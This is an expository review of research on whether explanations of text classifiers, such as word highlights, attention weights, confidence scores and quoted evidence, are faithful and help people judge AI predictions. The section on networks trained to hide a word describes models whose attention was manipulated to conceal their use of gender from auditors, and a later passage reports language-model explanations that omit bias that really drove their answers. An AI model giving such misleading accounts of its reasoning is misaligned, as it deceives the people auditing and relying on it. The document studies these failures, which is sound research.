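Plausibility, the match with human marks, is 1 if a method ranks every word that people marked above all the others. LIME did little better than random scores on plausibility but had the best results in both deletion tests. Attention matched the human marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness in five of the other six collections. LIME may have this advantage partly because it calculates its weights by deleting words, and the tests also delete words.

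The main objection to the tests is that deletion creates unnatural texts, such as "A and film". A network trained on complete reviews may react to the broken sentence as well as to the missing evidence, so a drop in probability doesn't show how much the deleted words mattered in the original.

Some of the benchmark's results are hard to interpret for this reason. In a collection of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, sufficiency for LIME was −0.154, which means the probability the network gave its answer was on average about 15 percentage points higher with only LIME's top words than with the whole passage. The omitted words may have been evidence against the answer, or the network may have become overconfident on fragments, and the score would be the same in both cases.

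One remedy, called ROAR, is to retrain the model on texts with words deleted, so that such texts are no longer unlike its training data. DeYoung and colleagues instead reuse the existing model, which takes much less computation. Retraining also has a drawback in principle, because the new model may learn to rely on other words and is not the model whose highlights people saw. DeYoung and colleagues describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

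### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights were a popular source of highlights because many networks calculate them anyway. In the networks discussed here, a recurrent layer processes the text in both directions and produces a set of numbers for each word. Attention then gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network predicts from the weighted average of these sets. A large weight does not necessarily mean that the word caused the prediction, although it is easy to interpret it that way.

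In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights explain a model's prediction only if they roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance and if different weights would lead to different predictions. They found that neither condition held reliably.

The first check compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods rank all words in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. On film reviews, the τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37, and the τ between attention and deletion averaged about 0.30. A τ of 0.37 means that two methods put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network without a recurrent layer, the τ between attention and gradients was about 0.65.

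For the second check, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights of a trained network and left everything else unchanged. The network gave a review containing "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same 0.01 probability. Shuffling this review's weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a highlight on either would be misleading.

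The recurrent layer probably explains much of this. By the time the network applies attention, the numbers for "was" already contain information about neighbouring words, including "waste". A highlight on "was" then marks where the network found useful information, even though that information came from other words.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence about weak correlations but not the argument from replaced weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights gives a combination that no training produced. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the collection has 179 words, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have more than one valid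 explanation, so finding another does not make the original false.

The simplest of several tests they proposed themselves was to give every word the same weight. This hardly reduced accuracy on two collections of news texts, so attention contributed little there and the attention weights could not explain much. Accuracy fell somewhat more on the film reviews.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the recurrent network's attention weights were useful to a different model, a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. On film reviews, the simple network's F1 score, a measure that penalizes both false positives and missed positives, was 0.863 when it weighted all words equally, 0.888 when it learned its own weights, and 0.905 when it used fixed weights from the recurrent network. The attention weights therefore contained information about which words mattered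 for the task, though not necessarily about how the recurrent network had used those words.

They also repeated the search for alternative weights more strictly, by training a whole second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention:

cost = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. One imitating network matched the original's F1 score on film reviews with clearly different attention, but the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights from these imitating networks in the simple network, it did much worse on three of the four collections, and its score on film reviews fell to 0.700.

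Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Other models can imitate a model's predictions while using different attention weights, which is a reason not to treat attention as the only true account of a prediction, but it doesn't make attention meaningless.

Later work questioned the imitation test too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the second network has to copy the first one's mistakes as well as its right answers, which may push it towards the same patterns and attention. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method failed to produce different attention in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The result from film reviews may therefore not hold for other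 tasks.

### Networks trained to hide a word

Pruthi and colleagues approached the problem from the point of view of an auditor who looks at attention to check whether a model uses gender. They trained networks with an added penalty:

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on forbidden words)

The forbidden words included "he", "she", "Mr" and "Ms". With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a network that puts 50% of its attention on such words and 0.01 for one that puts 1% there. Training can reduce the penalty by moving attention to other words, even if the network still uses the forbidden ones.

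To make gender a useful clue, the researchers removed nine out of ten biographies of female surgeons and male physicians, then trained recurrent networks on the rest.

| Recurrent network | Accuracy | Attention on gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Trained with the penalty (λ = 0.1) | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Trained with gender words made anonymous | 93.3% | – |

The penalty almost eliminated attention on gender words without lowering accuracy. A network that couldn't use those words was about three points less accurate, so the penalized network was evidently still using them.

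A related task showed how this was possible. The researchers trained networks to identify a person's gender from a text in which only the pronouns gave a sure answer. They set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero. The recurrent network still got more than 99% right, because its recurrent layer had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler network without that layer fell to about 50%, because during training it had kept a tiny weight on the pronouns and made the numbers representing them much larger.

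Three graduate students then looked at highlights from the physician and surgeon networks and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction for each of 50 biographies per network. They thought it had in 66% of cases with normal attention and in none with the penalized network. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The normal highlights scored 3.00 and the penalized network's misleading ones scored 2.67. Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation method scored 1.00 because they often fell on a single uninformative word.

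The test had only three participants, although their answers were almost identical. It shows that an unfaithful highlight can lead people to a false belief about a model. The participants didn't classify the biographies, so the test doesn't show how such a highlight affects their decisions.

In work from 2020 onwards, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend grading faithfulness on a scale instead of calling an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful. They also spell out assumptions behind common tests. One of these, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) quotes, is that models reason in the same way if and only if their predictions match. Arguments based on imitators, networks that give the same answers as another network but with different attention, need something like this assumption. If the two networks must be reasoning in the same way, at least one set of attention weights is unfaithful,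 but if they can reach the same answers by reasoning differently, both sets might be faithful.

According to Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish two purposes that a highlight can serve. It can be a summary that contains everything needed for the decision, or it can point to some influential evidence without being complete. A reader who takes ten coloured words in a hotel review for a summary will misunderstand them if the method only picked the words with the ten largest weights, even if the highlight is accurate.

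### Gendered and job-related words in biographies

If people can use highlights to evaluate a prediction, highlighted words that look like bad reasons should lead them to reject wrong labels more often than right ones. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this by asking 600 people to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher.

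The researchers trained two classifiers that used no words in common. One could use only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only words that predicted gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also less obvious words such as "engineering". Both were logistic regressions, which add up word weights and convert the total into a probability. The researchers chose this simple model so that the highlights, produced with LIME, would be faithful.

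They then chose biographies for which the two classifiers predicted the same label with similar probabilities. One group saw these labels with job-related highlights, another with gendered highlights, and a third with no highlights. The highlight colours showed which label each word supported. The labels were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors fitted a stereotype, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

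| What people saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 59.5% |
| Label and job-related highlights | 56.9% |
| Label and gendered highlights | 58.0% |

The differences are within chance, and copying every label would have given 57.1%. People did reject labels more often when gendered words were highlighted than when job-related words were, by 4.5 percentage points according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga. But the highlights did not make them better at choosing which labels to reject. Compared with people who saw no highlights, those who saw gendered words highlighted rejected significantly more correct labels, and those who saw job-related words highlighted rejected somewhat fewer wrong ones, though the second difference was only borderline significant.

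Without highlights, people misjudged 41.3% of the women professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the men professors. With gendered highlights, that gap shrank from 19.3 to 9.7 points. Participants became more willing to reject "teacher" as a label for women, whether or not it was right, and they also misjudged more men professors as teachers. Gendered highlights mostly changed who was misjudged, so the smaller gap alone does not show that decisions improved. With job-related highlights, the gap grew.

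The choice of biographies limits what the experiment could have found. The classifiers labelled six women as teachers, of whom three were teachers and three were professors. The men labelled as professors were also evenly split between the two jobs. Someone who noticed the bias and rejected every "teacher" label for a woman would have corrected three errors and made three new ones. Knowing that a model uses gender could help more where its stereotyped predictions are usually wrong. Participants could still have read the biographies more closely when the reasons looked bad, but their accuracy shows no sign that this helped.

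Participants also rated the AI's fairness, giving it an average of 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered. Those who gave the lowest ratings had rejected 52% of its labels, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Again, the extra rejections included right and wrong labels in about equal proportion. Participants rated the AI after making their decisions, so disagreeing with it may also have made them think it less fair.

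Both sets of highlights were faithful by design but differed in how reasonable they looked, so the experiment tested plausibility. Highlighting words that looked reasonable made people accept more of the AI's labels, and highlighting words that looked suspicious made them accept fewer. Neither detectably improved their ability to tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

### Misreading an accurate display

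A faithful highlight can still mislead readers if they misread the colours. Schuff and colleagues tested this by asking 50 online workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important particular words had been to a model. Each worker rated one word in each of 150 short reviews. The shades of red were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from that of the word.

Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because their coloured patches were larger. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ones. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. People seem to have mixed their own opinion of a word's importance with what the display showed them.

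The effect of word length also appeared with German texts, and with English texts using real scores from Integrated Gradients. Showing the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds removed the effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same influence of word length and capital letters in Wikipedia texts, with both random and SHAP scores. It also found that the words next to a highlighted word changed how important people thought the highlighted word was.

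People in these studies rated importance and did not judge whether a prediction was right. Rating a full stop's importance as 3 instead of 6 may not matter to someone deciding whether a review is positive, but it would matter if the full stop were the only sign that the model had learned something absurd.

### Words that language models cite

People can ask a language model to quote the words that led to its answer. The model generates these quotes the same way it generates any other text, so the quoted words may not be the ones that influenced the answer.

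Many studies of such lists measure plausibility. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini quote evidence for their labels in five datasets, and compared the quotations with evidence people had marked. It describes the results as promising for tools that show quotations to users, who can check a quotation against the text more easily than a free-form explanation. But a model could quote the passage a person would mark and still have reached its label in another way.

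Other work tries to measure influence directly. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) measures whether a model mentions words with a large effect more often than words with a small one, so listing every word would not earn a good score. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a feature attribution method to pick influential words in tweets, and built explanations from them for training. In a check of 1,000 examples, these explanations scored higher on a measure of faithfulness than the models' original ones. The paper calls its training examples "pseudo-faithful" because nobody knows the true reasons for the models' answers.

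*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to change one piece of information in the text, such as a person's gender, while keeping the sentences natural. If the answer changes but the explanation never mentions gender, the explanation has omitted a real influence. The study found explanations that concealed social bias in this way, and others that misrepresented which medical evidence had affected an answer. It examined ideas in free-form explanations, not quoted words, but the same test could apply to quotations.

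Other results are more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted another model's answers to altered questions, with and without its explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This does not contradict the findings on hidden bias, because an explanation can contain real information about a model and still omit something important. Very weak models gave less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not consistently more faithful.

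Deletion tests may suit language models poorly. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions and cite different words each time. If the answer changes after a word is deleted, the deletion may not be the cause, so a single run is not good evidence. Different tests can also give conflicting results about which explanations are faithful, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes choosing between tests as an unsolved problem.

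### From faithful highlights to better decisions

The argument for faithful highlights is that they show people when a model has used a bad reason, so people can reject its wrong answers. Researchers have tested parts of this argument and shown that some methods find words that influence the model more than randomly selected words do, that misleading highlights can hide a model's use of gender, and that highlighting suspicious-looking words makes people reject more labels.

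None of these experiments isolated the effect of faithfulness on decisions. That would require comparing two equally convincing highlights for the same prediction, only one of them faithful, and recording how often people followed correct and incorrect labels. Lai and Tan's random highlights were both less faithful and less convincing than the real ones. A 2021 sentiment experiment used phrases marked by experts, which also differ from a model's own highlights in both respects. Carton and colleagues came closer by comparing a toxicity model's own highlights with keywords from a separate classifier, but many of the comments in their study had few highlights of either kind.

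The argument also assumes that bad-looking reasons are a sign of wrong answers, which need not be true of faithful highlights. A model can be right for reasons that people find strange, such as the word "Chicago" in a hotel review.

A reader who rejects a classifier's label whenever the highlighted words look like bad reasons will do better than the classifier only if such highlights are much more common among its errors than among its right answers. If the classifier is right 87% of the time, they must be more than about 6.7 times as common (0.87 ÷ 0.13). None of these experiments measured how much more common they were.

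## Sentiment reviews and the comparison with a confidence score, 2021

People who judged fake hotel reviews with a classifier's help would have been most accurate if they had copied its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in eight studies that seemed to support explanations. In these studies, an AI advised people and explained its advice. People did better with this help than alone, but never as well as the AI by itself. Seven of the studies gave figures.

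| Task | Measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (2019) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews (2020) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Low blood oxygen during surgery | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Loan defaults | Rescaled Brier score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
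| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The 74.6% in the first row comes from Lai and Tan's group with a stated accuracy. Using the 72.5% from their heatmap group instead would make the criticism slightly stronger. Bansal and colleagues mention one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but it had no simple comparison, such as showing people only the title.

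As with the hotel reviews, explanations could have raised accuracy in these studies just by persuading people to agree with the AI. An AI that is much more accurate than the people it advises also makes few errors for them to catch, and people working alone may get most of those same cases wrong.

### An AI about as accurate as its readers

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether a review was mostly positive or negative; one task used beer reviews and the other used book reviews. The third task used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

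For the reviews, the researchers trained RoBERTa as the classifier and used LIME to find the important words. In a pilot, unaided people had judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly. The researchers then picked 50 clear-cut reviews of each kind, on which the classifier was right 84% of the time (42 of 50).

Every group with AI help saw a confidence score. RoBERTa's raw scores were a poor guide to how often it was right, so the researchers first corrected them using separate reviews. The groups differed in what else they saw:

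| Version | What accompanied the review |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
| Confidence only | The predicted label and confidence score |
| One label | The same, with highlights for the predicted label |
| Both labels | The same, with highlights for each label in its own colour |
| Switching | Highlights for both labels when confidence was low, otherwise for the predicted label only |
| Switching, expert phrases | The same, with phrases that a researcher had chosen |

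The switching version came out of another pilot with beer reviews. Highlights for the predicted label had made people more likely to accept wrong labels, and highlights for both labels did so to a lesser degree. Some reviews begin with praise and end with a complaint. A reader can easily stop at the praise if only that is coloured, but is less likely to if the complaint is coloured too. But highlights for both labels seemed less helpful when the classifier was right. The researchers hoped to keep the advantages of each approach by highlighting evidence for the other label only when the classifier was unsure.

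The threshold was the median confidence score, 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for book reviews, so half of the reviews fell on each side. For one book review, the classifier wrongly predicted "positive" with 62.7% confidence. Readers of the expert version saw the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another.

Participants earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Copying the classifier would have given them 84% accuracy, too low for either bonus, so they had a reason to look for its mistakes. They learned after each review whether their answer was correct.

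### Results for beer and book reviews

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| People with label and confidence score | 89% |
| The same, with highlights for the predicted label | 88% |

People who saw the label and confidence score achieved complementary performance, which nobody had done in the earlier studies in the table. Adding highlights did not significantly improve this performance (p = 0.24) or accuracy on book reviews (p = 0.22). The versions with highlights for both labels or switching highlights did no better.

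Many of the null results in earlier experiments were too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit, but this one is fairly precise. Individual scores varied by only five or six points around the average, so with about 100 people per group, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 1.5 points either way. One-label highlights are unlikely to raise scores on these 50 beer reviews by more than about half a point.

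A simple calculation suggests why the confidence score was so hard to improve on. Seven of the classifier's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with low confidence. If a reader copied the classifier on the 25 confident reviews, they would get 24 right. If they ignored it on the other 25 and matched the overall accuracy of unaided people (82%), their total would be 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. A reader could therefore reach the observed accuracy without looking at the highlighted words. Real readers probably didn't follow this rule exactly, and reviews that are hard for the classifier may be hard for people too.

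Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written answers about how people had used the AI, and 90 mentioned the confidence score. About a quarter of these gave a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI, typically between 80% and 100%. People who had highlights mentioned the score about as often as people who didn't, so the highlights don't seem to have stopped people from using the score.

On beer reviews, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference hidden in the overall averages. People who saw only the confidence score were 89% accurate, while the classifier was right 84% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 31% of its wrong labels. By making people more likely to follow the classifier, highlights could therefore lose some of those corrections.

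Book reviews were an exception. When the classifier was wrong, highlights for the predicted label improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could already judge these reviews correctly. After seeing the classifier make obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to rely on it less. In written answers, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% of those who judged beer reviews. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers.

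This explains why people might have resisted the highlights, but not why they did better with them than without them. Perhaps a highlight on weak evidence made a mistake easier to see. But the result is based on only eight reviews, and the researchers give no significance test for it. If the 5% means percentage points, it adds 0.8 points to accuracy over all 50 reviews.

People and the classifier were also less closely matched in accuracy on book reviews than the pilot had suggested. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beyond AI advice* and put people's unaided accuracy at 88%, four points above the classifier's. People therefore had less to gain from its advice.

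### Why switching highlights and expert phrases did not help

When the classifier was unsure, the switching highlights showed evidence for both labels. People who saw them agreed with the classifier less often in these cases than people who saw evidence only for its prediction, but their overall accuracy was no better.

This is less surprising given how often the classifier was right. Even in the low-confidence half, it labeled 18 reviews correctly and seven incorrectly. If readers became 10 percentage points less likely to follow it, whatever its answer, they would lose 1.8 right answers on average and gain 0.7. Doubting the classifier helps only if readers do so mainly when its label is wrong. In the confident half, readers had to find the one wrong label among 25, and the highlights showed no evidence against it.

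Participants in the beer pilot had complained that some highlights made no sense. That pilot used a simpler classifier, but poor highlights could still explain the lack of benefit. To test this, one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each label in every review. These expert phrases, shown only in the switching version, did not significantly improve accuracy over LIME's words on either beer (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43).

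However, more people called the expert phrases useful than LIME's words, by 53% to 38% on beer reviews and 50% to 40% on book reviews. Buçinca and colleagues had also found in 2020 that people do not necessarily make better decisions with the explanations they prefer.

The way the researcher chose the phrases probably limited how useful they could be. A convincing phrase for the wrong label makes the mistake more persuasive. The phrases also came from the researcher's reading of the review, so they could not show that the classifier had relied on something irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should inform people about when the AI's reasoning is sound, and that making them as convincing as possible may be the wrong aim.

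### Written arguments on law-school questions

In the LSAT part of the experiment, participants saw written arguments of up to two sentences instead of highlights. Each question has four possible answers, and colouring words in the question can't show that one statement contradicts another. A researcher shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

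RoBERTa got 65% of the 20 selected questions right, and unaided people in a pilot got 67%. Showing people its answer and confidence score made them 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than unaided participants. Adding an argument for its answer made no significant difference (p = 0.64). As with beer reviews, the argument raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

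To test whether participants trusted the AI too much, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compared them with an ideal decision-maker who sees a person's answer and the AI's and chooses between them. They split participants' shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely when the two answers differed, and the loss from following it on the wrong questions. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

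The ideal decision-maker in the main analysis is a very high standard, because the calculation assumes each question's correct answer could be known from the data. The researchers report that a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

### Limits of the design

Each collection had only eight wrong labels, and everyone saw the same ones in the same order. Recruiting more people would make the averages for these reviews more precise, but it wouldn't show what would happen with other errors. The study also left out ambiguous reviews because answers can't be scored when no label is clearly right, though these may be the texts people would most want help with.

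Participants got feedback after every review, whereas in most work people may learn of a mistake much later or never. The feedback let them learn how reliable the AI was and at what confidence it tended to fail, which probably made the confidence score more useful. It may also have taught some of them to distrust misleading highlights. The results may therefore differ where people get no feedback.

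Every group that saw the predicted label also saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would have helped people who had only the label. Lai and Tan, and later Schemmer and colleagues, made that comparison with hotel reviews. Highlights might help people who have no confidence score but add nothing for people who already have one.

The study also measured performance only by accuracy. Among participants who mentioned using highlights, 27% of those with beer reviews and 32% of those with book reviews said they used them to read faster. Only 17% said they used them to check the AI's decision. Saving time without reducing accuracy would be a benefit, but the study did not test for it. Skimming could also explain part of the harm on beer reviews, since a reader who looks only at coloured words sees mainly the evidence for the predicted label.

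Bansal and colleagues suspect that timing mattered too, because participants saw the AI's label and highlights along with the review, which made it hard to form an independent opinion. Berger and colleagues used existing data from ten experiments, including the beer and book reviews, to test a way around this. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten experiments, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, although the gain for beer reviews was too small to matter in practice. It also requires a second person, for book reviews about 22% of the time.

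### What a highlight can add to the text and the score

A highlight marks words that the reader can already see. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out what such a display could be worth. They begin with an ideal reader who knows how likely each label is for any given text and always chooses the likelier one. In a task with two labels, this reader's accuracy is:

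ideal accuracy = average of max[P(positive | what the reader sees), P(negative | what the reader sees)]

The value of an extra piece of information is the amount by which it raises this average. For highlights, the increase is zero, because:

P(positive | text, prediction, highlights) = P(positive | text, prediction)

LIME computes the highlights from the text and the classifier's output. If the ideal reader thinks a review has a 70% chance of being positive, highlighting the word "dull" is no reason to change that estimate, because the reader has already taken "dull" and the rest of the review into account.

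By the same reasoning, the prediction and confidence score would be useless to an ideal reader who sees everything the classifier sees. Yet real people gained seven points on beer reviews from seeing the label and score. The proof therefore allows highlights to help people, but any benefit must come from people's failure to use all the information in the text.

Guo and colleagues describe how the effect of highlighted words might depend on the reader. Someone who reads carelessly, or doesn't know which details matter, may find it easier to learn from a few marked words than from the whole review. Someone who understands the text but decides hastily can compare the marked words with their own view of what makes a review positive to estimate whether the label is right. But someone who doesn't know which words go with which label can't judge a highlight. They would need more direct information,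 such as the probability that the AI is correct, which a confidence score provides.

Most people can recognize praise and complaints in beer and book reviews, so highlights may add little. The researchers estimated how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the explanation in addition to people's own decisions. For these reviews, the gain was close to zero for every kind of highlight except one-label highlights on book reviews, which had also seemed to help when the classifier was wrong. For hotel reviews, heatmaps and example reviews did contain information that people's decisions lacked.

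They also estimated how each version changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Highlights added to label and confidence score | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One label | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Both labels | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Switching | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Switching, expert phrases | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

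On hotel reviews, by contrast, the estimated gain over the label alone was 10 points for the real heatmap (7 to 13) and 7 points for a heatmap on random words (3 to 10). This fits the criticism that much of the benefit in the earlier studies may have come from persuasion.

Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit on beer and book reviews before anyone ran the experiment. That is plausible, but they applied it afterwards, to the same data. They also had to group the texts and explanations to make the calculation possible, and with only 50 reviews per collection, the estimates are rough.

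Berger and colleagues reach a compatible result by separating people's general willingness to take advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. People could have done much better with hotel reviews just by taking more advice, but with book reviews they would have needed to become much better at recognizing wrong advice. Explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong across the 16 versions with explanations they examined from four datasets.

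Researchers disagree about what kind of explanation could help people. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this too narrow. Telling people that a model is unreliable doesn't verify any particular answer, but it can lead them to make better use of their own knowledge. With a short beer review, people can easily verify the AI's answer by reading the review, even without highlights.

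Hullman's research group at Northwestern University, the Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), has since proposed ILIV-SHAP, a version of SHAP that highlights information that complements what people already use. It would help more in a task like detecting fake hotel reviews than in one where readers already notice most of the evidence.

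## Question answering and reading comprehension, 2019–2024

A beer review can praise the smell and then complain about the taste, so someone who sees only the praise highlighted still has to read the rest. The answer to a factual question is often easier to check, because one sentence can settle it. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that is asked how many seasons of the television series *Marco Polo* there are. It answers "two" and quotes a Wikipedia sentence about Netflix cancelling the series after two seasons.

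A quotation can also reveal a mistake. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the same system answered "30". The sentence it quoted gave 30 as the combined total for the National and American Leagues, with 15 teams in each.

Quotations like these are rationales and don't come from feature attribution, but like highlights, they direct the reader to one part of a text. Guo and colleagues proved that highlights are worthless to an ideal reader who already has the whole text. People who ask a search-based system a question usually don't have it, so a quotation can tell them something new.

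### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether an answer is worth checking. In their view, overreliance is a choice to save effort, and an explanation reduces it only if it makes checking easy enough.

A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the probability that the machine is right, k the effort of checking its answer with the explanation, and t the effort of doing the task alone. If checking and working alone both always lead to the right answer, the person's options are worth:

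following the machine unchecked = pV

checking its answer = V − k

working alone = V − t

Checking the machine's explanation is the best option when the effort of checking, k, is less than both the effort of doing the task unaided, t, and (1 − p)V, where p is the chance that the machine is right and V is the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 15 cents and the machine is right half the time, checking is worthwhile only when it takes less than 7.5 cents' worth of effort. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people gain nothing from the explanation.

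Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance, or how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, people who saw an explanation overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when a right answer earned more money.

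Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They cite the law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used as one example. Fok and Weld make a related argument that highlights based on feature importance may show that a word was relevant but usually don't let people check the answer.

Question-answering experiments are a better test here than maze experiments because they use text and because they differed greatly in how much reading an explanation could save.

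### One sentence instead of a search

González and colleagues asked 525 online workers to accept or reject a system's answers to questions that people had typed into Google. The system searched Wikipedia for relevant passages and took a short answer from one of them. Each worker judged 40 questions, half of which the system had answered correctly. Workers earned a 15-cent bonus for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer did not change the bonus. The researchers told workers not to look anything up and monitored whether they left the page.

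The study had seven groups of 75 people. Some groups heard the system's replies, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them. All but one group received a confidence score, which the researchers adjusted to match how often the system was right. In the table, the share of right answers accepted is calculated from the published accuracy and the share of wrong answers accepted.

| What people received | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
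|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | 57.2% | – | – |
| Spoken answer and confidence score | 68.1% | about 76% | 40% |
| The same, with one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | about 85% | 34% |
| The same, with a one-sentence summary | 71.3% | – | – |
| The same, with a paragraph of evidence | 70.4% | – | – |
| Written answer, confidence score and sentence | 74.7% | about 81% | 32% |
| Written answer, confidence score and paragraph | 77.6% | about 85% | 30% |

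Hearing one sentence of evidence made people 7.5 points more accurate than hearing only the answer and its confidence score (p < 0.01). They accepted significantly more right answers and significantly fewer wrong ones. Highlights on hotel and beer reviews had not convincingly done the same.

The gain came from people better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, not from accepting more answers. In the four groups with complete figures, people accepted between 57% and 60% of all answers, with or without evidence. The acceptance rate was higher for right answers than for wrong ones by about 36 points with the confidence score alone and about 51 points with the spoken sentence. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, by contrast, the heatmap had raised agreement.

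Accuracy was 77.6% with the written paragraph and 70.4% with the spoken one (p < 0.01), although both contained the same information. Unlike the written paragraph, the spoken one was not significantly better than the confidence score alone. The difference may be partly due to the time needed to check each version. People took about 16 seconds per question, including the decision, with the written paragraph and 45 with the spoken one. Listeners can't skip to the relevant part as readers can, and 78% of those who gave usable feedback on the spoken paragraph wanted something shorter.

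The only group given just an answer and a confidence score heard them, so the written versions had no written comparison group. Some of the advantage of written evidence over that group may therefore come from reading instead of listening. This doesn't affect the comparison between the spoken sentence and the spoken confidence score.

The choice of questions also matters. González and colleagues removed cases in which the system gave a right answer but quoted irrelevant evidence, so participants could be sure that an answer was wrong if the evidence didn't support it. That is not always true of a real system. But they also removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place in reply to a question about a date, many of which people would have caught without any evidence.

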